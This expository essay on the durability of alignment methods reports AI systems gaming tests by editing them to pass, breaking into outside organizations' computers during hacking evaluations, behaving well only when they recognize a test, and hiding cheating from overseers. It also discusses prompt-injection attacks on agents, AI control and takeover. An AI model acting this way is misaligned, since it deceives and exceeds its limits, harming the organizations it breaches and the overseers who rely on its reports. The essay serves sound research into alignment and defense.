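Both of these 2025 position papers conclude that researchers should spend more time on smaller, well-defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues propose measuring one type of harm at a time, since a combined score may mix a lack of robustness with a difference in policy. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. They also recommend open models and shared leaderboards. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real weakness in a product can be valuable even when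 "harm" has no exact definition. But for scientific progress they want formal problems, such as robustness within a norm ball, and they argue that researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that the field has become messy because it now deals with real security problems instead of toy ones. Norm balls have limited realism, which gives this objection some support, but they also made it possible to find out which claims were false. The test for StruQ has the same benefit on a language model, because a program can check without a judge whether an attacker made the model print a fixed phrase. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker could do this in every case they tried. Prompt injection is often suited to tests like this, because there is a record of whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file.

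### Guarantees from system design

Prompt injection also allows a different kind of defense. The worst damage comes from an agent's actions, and ordinary software can control those even if the model is easily fooled. Debenedetti, Shumailov, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used this approach in CaMeL, which they proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL separates deciding what to do from reading untrusted text. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted material but cannot use tools. A conventional software interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that breaks a stated rule, such as sending a private file to an address found on a web page.

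Suppose a user asks to have the date in their dentist's latest email added to a calendar, and someone has hidden an instruction in that email to delete all files. The program opens the email, extracts the date and creates the calendar entry. It has no step that deletes files, and nothing in the email can add one, but the email could still supply a false date.

This guarantee holds regardless of a model's weights, architecture or resistance to manipulation, so developers can replace the models without a new proof. It requires that the interpreter work correctly and that the rules cover the actions that matter. It does not protect against jailbreaks, because there the attacker is the user, whose request the system trusts. It also does not stop a malicious web page from distorting a summary that the user reads and believes.

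This defense makes the agent less useful. People often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, as in "do the tasks on the list my manager sent". The program can't contain those steps in advance, because the agent learns of them only by reading the list. The system must either refuse or ask the user to approve each step, and a user who sees many such requests may start approving them without reading. Someone also has to write rules for every tool. Strict rules block legitimate work, while loose ones let some attacks through, and no theorem about the interpreter can determine how strict the rules should be.

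## What has been proved about alignment methods

CaMeL's guarantee covers the program that actually runs. Most theorems about alignment methods cover something simpler than the deployed system, and the methods that companies use most have no theorem behind them. The methods fall into four classes:

- A *system proof* covers the network or program that developers deploy.
- An *idealized proof* covers a simplified version, such as a training game between perfect players.
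- A *formal program* has a mathematical argument for why it should work, and perhaps theorems about parts of it, but nobody has yet turned it into a usable method.
- A *tuned method* has measurements to support it but no proof that it produces good behavior.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

A robustness certificate covers the neighborhood of one input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how often a network is right over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention head and lacks most other parts of a normal transformer. On average, the networks are right 99.92% of the time.

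There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. But each number added to the list multiplies that count by 64. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs, using mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Their networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so a 40 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of a 30.

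Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any network of this design, never overestimates the network's true accuracy. The second is running that calculation on one network, which gives a proven lower limit on its accuracy.

The best of the shorter proofs uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average. For example, if the network is right on the inputs (5, 5, 40, 9) and (12, 12, 40, 9), it is also right on (5, 12, 40, 9). Gross and colleagues proved a version of this property, so they only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs approximate parts of the network and assume the worst case for the rest.

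| Proof | Proven accuracy, average | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Assume the worst about some components separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The averaging trick addresses a problem that also affects interval bounds, which treat linked quantities as independent. Suppose the score is $f + g$, with $f = -y$ and $g = y + z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ is −1 or 1. The true minimum is −1. Minimizing $f$ and $g$ separately gives −10 and −1, a total of −11. If we first move the average of $g$ over $z$, which is $y$, from $g$ to $f$, the parts become 0 and $z$, and their separate minimums add up to exactly −1.

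No such trick worked for every part of the network. Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each of several matrices that the network multiplies together. Each simplification introduced a small error, and they knew of no reason why the errors should cancel, so they had to assume the errors added up in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small across layers, and they call this a key challenge for the approach.

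The general argument holds for any weights, so after retraining a network of the same design, one need only rerun the calculation. The new limit will be tight if the network has learned the same algorithm, as all 151 did. A new architecture is harder, because the weighted-average property comes from the network's simple design. Gross and colleagues leave larger models with the usual additional layers to future work. The later *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a more modest use for compact proofs than guaranteeing safety. It presents them mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a better explanation gives a tighter limit from a shorter proof.

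The assumption most likely to fail on a new model is that people can explain nearly everything the network does. Erase-and-check and CaMeL do not need this assumption because their guarantees, which are also system proofs, do not cover the model's own computation.

### Debate and its idealized players

Debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it for questions too complex for the judge to check alone. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, picks one he believes is false. Alice then breaks that one down, and they repeat this until the claim is simple enough for the judge to check. If every claim splits into ten and the debate goes six levels deep, the whole argument contains a million simple claims, but the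 judge checks only one.

Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. But one debater must be able to tell which of the other's claims is false, which may take far more computation than making them up.

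Barnes described the resulting problem in 2020 and called it "obfuscated arguments". Suppose Alice says that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so both know that one of her claims is false. But finding the false one means factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Bob has to guess, and he will probably lose even though he is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments also arose without prompting in experiments.

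Researchers have since weakened the assumption about the debaters in three steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which an honest debater needs only moderate computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The judge still answers very few questions, but the rules require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check, which in the example means all million claims.

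The 2025 protocol lets the debaters skip most of the argument again. Bob now gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true, instead of looking for the false one. Alice has to pick a claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low and Alice earns little.

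An honest Alice now has a harder task, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many claims at once. The theorem therefore requires a stable argument, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that any single claim is wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\,\epsilon$, for some fixed $\rho$.

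For example, suppose Alice claims that a drug works because most published trials support it. If two thirds of the trials support it, at least one sixth of all trials, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$. If only 50 of 99 trials support it, a single error can overturn the majority, so $\rho = 50$.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, turned this into a simpler protocol. Bob may object that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, using probabilities that he can calculate from the structure of the argument. In the drug example he picks among the supporting trials, and if Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim. If this happens at each of $d$ levels, he catches her with probability

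$$P(\text{Alice loses}) \ge \rho^{-d}$$

For $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, one debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, so about 4,700 debates would catch it with 99% probability. If every claim split into 99 smaller ones, checking the whole argument would mean checking 9.5 billion claims.

This result is stronger than the one from 2025 in two ways. It holds for every question, while the earlier guarantee was an average over many questions. Bob can also use the same strategy against any Alice, while in 2025 his winning strategy depended on hers. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can access human judgment only by asking the judge questions.

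The stability condition excludes many arguments. If a conclusion needs every one of $q$ steps to be right, as long mathematical derivations often do, then $\rho = q$ and debate takes about as much work as checking every step. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for fuzzy human judgments, since one should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain steps all being right. That is a sensible reason to reject such arguments, but a developer might still need to know whether one of them is correct.

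The theorems also idealize the judge by treating human judgment as a fixed function that gives one answer to each simple question. They define the correct answer to a large question as the one that follows from those simple answers, so the "correct" answer may be false if the judge is consistently wrong about some subject. If a debater can flatter or confuse the judge, the judge's answers no longer come from a fixed function, and the theorems don't apply.

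The theorems also do not show that training will produce honest debaters. They describe an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy, but training by gradient descent may not reach it. In the 2025 protocol, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, on a scale from −1 to 1. For $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$ that is 1/4,096, a weak training signal. Li and colleagues expect their kind of equilibrium to be easier to reach. Experiments with language models as both debaters and judges provide some evidence that debate makes judgments more accurate, but they did not test whether the theorems' conditions hold. Even if a model is honest in every debate during training, the theorems do not cover what it does after deployment when nobody is debating it.

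Theorems can also be wrong. The main theorem in an earlier version of the 2025 paper had an error that came from the definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error. This counts as refutation in the sense used for defenses, although the corrected theorem kept most of the original idea.

Changing the architecture hardly affects these results, because they aren't stated in terms of neural networks. They depend much more on how developers train the debaters and who judges them.

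### The search for mechanistic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers durability when choosing its methods. In *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, the group says it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see any plausible story of how the algorithm eventually breaks down. This standard lets researchers reject most ideas on paper, but they admit it may also make them miss methods that work by exploiting the structure of real networks.

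ARC wants to predict what a network will do by analyzing its weights, and then train the network against that prediction. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The other, which he considers much riskier, is that finding the explanation for a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network.

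The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of the possible benefit. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$, so a tester who runs the system on random inputs will almost certainly never see one. Someone who knows about the three events can estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the results.

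ARC's current goal is to estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does, without relying on sampling. If $M(x)$ is the network's output on a random input, averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$. The "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm achieve this accuracy in the same time. An explanation could just contain the answer, so ARC requires accuracy on average over many questions about the same network.

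The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose it tries 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method whose only other evidence is a rough argument that the average is 0 would estimate $100/2^n$. This requirement is meant for networks that may behave well only when someone is likely to be looking.

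In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that one can estimate a network's average output over random Gaussian inputs more efficiently than by sampling. Their proof covers wide MLPs with random weights. An MLP is a network in which every unit in a layer feeds into every unit in the next.

Part of the calculation is exact. If the input to a ReLU unit is a standard Gaussian variable, the unit's average output is

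$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. After the first layer, the values are only approximately Gaussian, so Wu and colleagues pass cumulants from layer to layer and drop the higher-order ones. The first cumulants are the means and covariances, and the later ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

For a network with $n$ units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. The new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, so at a width of 1,000 it is about 1,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in place of ReLU, and an error no larger than about $1/n$. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across a wide range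 of compute budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

The theorem covers random networks, but alignment concerns trained ones. The proof needs the dropped statistics to be small, which they are on average for random weights, but training can make them large. ARC did not expect the method to work even on a network with two layers of weights where only the second is trained, and as of 2025 it had made partial progress with a different approach. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes earlier work in which methods that use a network's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team then moved to simpler models, such as random MLPs, to develop the theory.

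The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives its author's own views, says that the group doesn't have one nontrivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. It hopes to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this as a precise conjecture.

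A network's finished weights may also hide what it does. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If someone did this to a network, analyzing its weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each structure as it forms. This requires the developer's cooperation from the start of training, so an outside auditor who receives only the finished model could not use the method.

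ARC's second bet is the assumption most likely to fail. The theorem about random networks is weak evidence for that bet, because random networks have no learned structure to explain.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader formal program with three parts in *Towards guaranteed safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

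Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a hospital. The world model contains equations for how rooms gain and lose heat, and the specification requires every ward to stay at or above 18 degrees. The verifier proves that the controller keeps every ward within this limit in any weather the model allows. If a nurse leaves a window open and the model contains no windows, a ward may get cold even though the proof is correct. A certificate for an image classifier has the same weakness if an attacker puts tape on a license plate and the certificate doesn't cover that kind of change.

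The usual objection is that this weakness gets much worse as systems become more general. Engineers have good equations for heat, but nobody has comparable equations for how people respond to a chatbot's advice, and nobody knows how to write "causes no serious harm" as a formula. ARC's plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behavior, which *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the most neglected part of the group's agenda. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI can answer that AI systems may help write world models and proofs, and that a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. This helps with the work of proving, but less with deciding whether the world model leaves out something important, which no proof checker can detect.

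The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI program. Guaranteed Safe AI is still a framework for future methods and has not produced a verified general-purpose AI system. Gross and colleagues cite it as part of the motivation for compact proofs, and their results suggest how far off such a system is. Without checking every input, they could prove only about 95% accuracy for a one-layer network at picking the largest of four numbers, a task that has a simple specification and does not require modeling the outside world.

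### Human feedback and written principles

The methods that developers actually use to shape the behavior of language models are tuned. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If it gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

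$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model.

There is a theorem about this last step. If the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, the best possible result of the training is

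$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For instance, if two answers were equally likely before training and their scores differ by one point, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the higher-scoring answer becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. This holds whether the answer scores higher because it is correct or because it merely sounds confident. The theorem is correct, but like the mathematics in several papers on broken image defenses, it does not prove what users care about.

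In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using a list of written principles, and its choices replace many of the human ones. Writing the principles down makes the developers' intentions easier to read and revise. The method adds no proof of alignment, because nothing guarantees that the judging model applies the principles as intended.

The evidence for these methods consists of measurements, some of them impressive. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

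Both methods need only a model that can learn from a score, so developers have used them on one generation of models after another without any new mathematics. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that most practical alignment work still consists of scaling up reinforcement learning and adjusting rewards by hand.

It is less clear how well the resulting good behavior lasts. Developers change the training data, the instructions to raters and the model at the same time, so comparing two generations of models rarely isolates the effect of the tuning method. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about failures. Li and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that learned to cheat in badly configured programming exercises, where a model may, for example, edit the tests so they always pass. In some cases the models then became dishonest or harmful in settings unrelated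 to programming.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. Also in July, Anthropic, which trains its models partly on written principles, disclosed that some of them had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The commenter on Christiano's essay believes that such incidents were about equally common in all developers' models, despite large differences in their approaches to alignment. This belief is based on impression rather than measurement,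 and hacking tests are an unusual setting. Still, the incidents show that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's approach reliably keeps current models within the limits their developers intended.

Christiano gives a reason to expect more of this. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever they catch it cheating. The model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating only where nobody will notice. Both earn the same reward, so the training does not favor honesty. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made the second outcome look more likely. He also says that current models already detect when developers are evaluating them. Good behavior in a test may then depend on the model recognizing the test, which weakens the main evidence for any tuned method.

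Christiano does not conclude that tuned methods have failed. He thinks developers have not pushed existing methods to their limits and could reduce the risk considerably by applying them better. The record of adversarial training supports separating the question of whether a method works in principle from whether developers have applied it well, because its principle lasted while many careless uses of it failed. RLHF would fail in principle if raters could not recognize a model's mistakes or deceptions even when someone pointed them out. Christiano expects this to happen eventually but says nobody knows when.

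The table shows what each proof covers and which of its assumptions a new architecture or training process is most likely to violate. For methods without a proof, it shows which of the method's own assumptions such a change is most likely to violate.

| Method | Class | What the proof covers | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | System proof | Accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers | People can explain nearly everything the network does |
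| Debate, 2018 | Idealized proof | What a judge can decide when both debaters play perfectly | Bob can find the false claim |
| Debate, 2023 | Idealized proof | An honest debater with limited computation beats an unlimited opponent | Debaters can write out the whole argument |
| Debate, 2025 and 2026 | Idealized proof | Honesty is a winning strategy when arguments tolerate small errors | Training reaches the equilibrium, and debaters cannot manipulate the judge |
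| ARC's mechanistic explanations | Formal program | Average outputs of wide networks with random weights | Explanations of trained networks are not much harder to find than the networks themselves |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Formal program | No general-purpose system yet | The world model includes everything that matters |
| RLHF | Tuned method | The best policy for a given score, but not whether the score is right | Raters can recognize bad answers |
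| Training on written principles | Tuned method | Nothing about the resulting behavior | Models apply the principles as intended in new situations |

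## Testing the argument from defenses to alignment methods

Anyone who cites adversarial defenses as evidence that theory-backed alignment methods will age well relies on four claims:

1. Certified defenses lasted because they had proofs.
2. Alignment methods face a search for their weak points like the one that broke heuristic defenses.
3. Researchers can state the behavior they want from an AI system as exactly as they can state a norm ball.
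4. Theory-backed alignment methods have proofs of the relevant kind.

If one of these claims is false, the conjecture may still be true, but the record of defenses gives it much less support.

### Proofs and modest claims

A correct proof protects a defense from refutation, but researchers also claimed less for certified defenses than for most of the defenses that attackers broke. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best certified accuracy is still about 40%, while many broken defenses had claimed accuracies of 50% or more. Adversarial training also lasted, even though it had no proof, and its claimed accuracy was close to the 47% that attackers later measured. Perhaps defenses last when the claims about them are modest, and a proof helps mostly by forcing researchers to claim less.

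Some cases count against this explanation. PixelDefend claimed 46% robust accuracy and ME-Net claimed about 35%, but stronger attacks reduced these to 9% and 15%. Both claims were false even though they were lower than the claim for adversarial training.

A small calculation shows that the record does little to distinguish the two explanations. The probabilities in the table are illustrative guesses. "Proofs last" means that methods with proofs usually last and methods without them usually fail. "Modest claims last" means that methods with modest claims usually last, with or without a proof.

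| Observation | Probability if proofs last | Probability if modest claims last |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracies stand | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Heuristic defenses with high claims fail | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training stands | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| PixelDefend and ME-Net fail | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| All four (product) | 0.254 | 0.259 |

The ratio of the two products is

$$\frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{modest claims last})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{proofs last})} = \frac{0.259}{0.254} \approx 1.02$$

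Someone who thought the explanations equally likely before seeing the record should therefore still consider them equally likely. Other guesses change the answer only moderately. Lowering the 0.35 to 0.20 favors modest claims by a factor of about 1.8, and lowering the 0.40 to 0.20 favors proofs by a factor of about 2.

Most of the record consists of defenses that claimed high robustness and were broken. These are the failures people remember, but they don't change the ratio. Both explanations predict them equally well, so ten more would multiply both columns by the same number.

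A proof behind an ambitious claim would be better evidence, but such cases are rare because proof techniques tend to give low figures. The closest case is randomized smoothing, whose certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 rose from 37% to 54.3% in three years. Nobody has refuted either figure. This favors proofs, but only proofs about the classifier that actually runs, since the derivation behind defensive distillation was also correct and gave no protection.

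Many alignment theorems do not cover the deployed system, so it matters whether proofs or modest claims explain the record of adversarial defenses. If proofs explain it, the record is weak evidence that methods backed by these theorems will last. If modest claims explain it, a tuned method that promises little could last as long as a theory-backed one.

### Other predictors of durability

The methods that lasted have other features that might explain their success.

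| Method | Proof of robustness | Simple objective | Strong test at publication | Gains from more compute | Claim refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Randomized smoothing | yes | yes | not needed | yes | no |
| Interval training | yes | yes | not needed | little | no |
| Defensive distillation | no | yes | no | unknown | yes |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | no | no | no | unknown | yes |

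A simple objective is not enough to make a defense hold up. Defensive distillation is about as simple as a defense can be, and it failed. Simplicity probably helps indirectly, because testers find the flaws of a simple method sooner. Developers have more ways to make mistakes when testing a defense with many parts, such as the one based on error-correcting codes.

Strong testing at publication fits the record better, but developers can't easily tell whether their own test was strong. Most of the papers in the 2020 re-evaluation included an adaptive attack, and their claims were still false. A test by outsiders who want to break the method is a better predictor, and alignment researchers can arrange one without a formal proof.

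We can use gains from more compute to predict whether people will keep using a method, but not to judge whether its claims are true. Nobody has refuted interval training, but the networks trained with it have hardly grown since 2018. Adversarial training, smoothing and, more recently, LipNeXt all improved when developers used more compute.

The essay *The Sweet Lesson* proposes to judge safety methods by this standard. It builds on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computing power have tended to beat methods built on human insight. A good safety method should likewise get safer as developers put more computing power into it. In the debate method, for instance, longer and deeper debates should make developers more confident that they are rewarding honesty. In AI control, developers design safeguards on the assumption that a model may be working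 against them. One team plays the hostile model and another defends, and playing longer should give a better estimate of how often a hostile model would succeed.

More compute helps only if the method approaches safe behavior as compute grows. *The Sweet Lesson* therefore proposes that theorists work out what a method would do with unlimited resources, and that experimenters check whether the theorists' conditions hold in practice. A comment on the essay shows why the limit matters, using the example of RLHF, which improves with more compute only up to a point. If developers keep optimizing a language model against the same reward model, the score continues to rise while the true quality of the answers starts to fall. A larger reward model reduces the gap. Someone who had measured only the early part of that curve would have concluded that RLHF passes the test.

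### Attackers, training pressure and evaluation awareness

Jailbreaks and prompt injections closely resemble image attacks, and the language model defenses that Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated failed much as the image defenses had.

Alignment researchers also worry about models that do harm when nobody is attacking them. Even without an attacker searching for weak points, a failure that occurs once in a billion cases may matter, because training is also a search. Suppose a training process could produce any of 1,000 models with equal probability. Of these, 900 cheat openly, 90 are honest, and 10 cheat only where nobody will notice. The developers penalize all the cheating they can see, which rules out the 900. This raises the share of hidden cheats from 1% to 10%, and the developers' tests can't distinguish them from the honest models.

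Some differences between training and an outside attacker favor developers. Someone attacking an image classifier usually knows every detail of the defense, while training receives only a score. Developers can therefore keep some tests out of training and learn from them later. This protection weakens if they keep adjusting the method until the results on those tests look good too. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano uses the joke name "grad student descent" for this kind of search by researchers.

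A model that recognizes tests creates a problem that doesn't arise with image classifiers, which give the same answer to the same picture in a laboratory and on a road. Suppose a language model misbehaves in 5% of risky situations, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Testers will then measure a rate of 0.5%. Running ten thousand more tests will make that estimate more precise, but won't move it closer to 5%.

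Christiano describes how this could get worse. A model with an ambitious long-term goal would have a reason to behave well in every evaluation, because good results lead to wide deployment. It might look better aligned than a model that cheats for short-term reward, and training would then reinforce the long-term goal. He thinks current models are focused on the task in front of them and would try to take control only if that helped with the task. Nobody has observed the worse case in a deployed system, so it remains an argument about what training rewards.

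If models recognize tests, the record of image defenses makes testing look more reliable than it will be for alignment. This helps the case for theory only where the theory does not depend on observed behavior. According to Christiano, most researchers train a model to do well in situations they can set up, and try to arrange the training so that the good behavior carries over to others, while ARC wants to estimate how the model would behave in situations that developers can't set up, and train on that estimate. The debate theorems, which cover only the debate itself, don't have this advantage.

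### Stating what an aligned system should do

A certificate requires an exact statement of what must not change. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that anyone can write such a statement for alignment with human intent. To decide whether an employee acted as a manager intended, the commenter argues, one would need to know the request, its purpose, whether the manager was mistaken, how the action affected others, and whether the employee could have asked for clarification. Whether an action is right depends on the setting. If an AI assistant books the cheapest flight, for example, no analysis of the model's weights can determine whether it did what the user wanted or left the user to spend a night in an airport.

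Christiano's replies to other readers suggest a partial answer. One reader asked how a mechanistic explanation would reveal that a chess program had decided to play badly. Christiano replied that the word "trying" would never appear in the explanation, but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where the program was not trying. Developers could similarly ask for the probability that something would look badly wrong if people investigated a particular incident. They would then need to define an alarming result of an investigation instead of defining good behavior. Christiano admits that this fails if a model takes control in a way that investigators would not notice, and says that this problem still needs philosophical work.

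Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, would change the goal instead. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he argues that AI systems should follow detailed specifications rather than derive their actions from a few abstract values. Countries work this way, with hundreds of thousands of pages of laws and regulations, and courts to settle contradictions. Where the specification is unclear, he thinks a system should do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. This makes part of the problem more exact, because a developer can check whether a system follows a precise rule. But no formula defines what a jury would find reasonable, and Barak says nobody yet knows how to make systems comply as reliably as he wants.

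Narrow rules, such as CaMeL's rule about where an agent may send private files, are easier to state. A supporter of theory could reasonably start with them, since a norm ball was also a narrow substitute for what people cared about. But such rules cover a small part of what people mean by alignment.

Data privacy gives some reason for hope, because it once looked just as vague. Companies used to protect people by removing names from data before publishing it. Netflix did this in 2006 with the film ratings of almost half a million customers. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later showed that eight ratings with approximate dates, two of them possibly wrong, were enough to single out 99% of the records. Also in 2006, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy, which requires a procedure $M$ for publishing statistics to satisfy

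$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

for every set of results $S$ and any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's data can make no result more than about 11% likelier, whatever else an attacker knows. Apart from programming mistakes such as the rounding flaw, this guarantee has held, while attackers have repeatedly defeated ad hoc anonymization.

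The comparison supports the view that proofs last once someone has found a good definition. But the definition guarantees less than people had wanted. A study that satisfies it may still show that smokers tend to get cancer, which reveals something about a smoker who never took part. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the same inequality allows a factor of about 22,000, so it guarantees almost nothing. Alignment researchers would need a definition that is exact enough to support proofs and still covers the harms that matter, and they don't have one for general-purpose models.

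### The theorems that exist

A few alignment methods have proofs about the system that runs, but the most ambitious ones rest on idealized proofs or on formal programs that nobody has completed. ARC's program shows how far such methods can be from a proof about a running system. The group hopes to train a program that finds explanations, which requires a loss function that measures how good an explanation is. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* defends the existence of such a loss with an analogy, which it presents as an intuition rather than a proof. Before anyone had trained large language models, one could have objected that they had too few parameters to memorize separately that apples fall and that pears fall, and would not learn when to replace such facts with a general rule. Training solved that problem anyway, so perhaps it can also find good explanations.

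ARC has since published general methods for estimating averages of random products and has started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. In the comments on his essay, Christiano says explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone. Another commenter claims to have derived the exact accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network from its weights, but keeps the code private.

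Supporters of theory can reply that a theorem is useful even before it covers a real system, because it lists the conditions to check. Tuned methods also depend on conditions, such as raters recognizing bad answers, but nobody knows whether all of them have been identified.

This is an advantage, but checking the conditions usually requires measurements. The debate theorems, for example, assume that arguments tolerate small errors. A developer would have to estimate this tolerance from arguments that models actually produce, and a model might produce fragile arguments only on questions that nobody has tested. The method therefore still relies on tests, though of a more specific question than whether the model is safe.

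### Forecasts for existing methods

Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers can no longer use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes human researchers obsolete.

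One of these numbers concerns a whole field and the other a single group with a deadline, so they don't directly compare tuned and theory-backed methods. They are still informative because Christiano works on theory himself. He thinks existing methods will probably remain usable in principle and ARC's theory will probably not be ready in time, and he works on it as a backup plan. He estimates that the group's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers a better return than most other safety projects offer.

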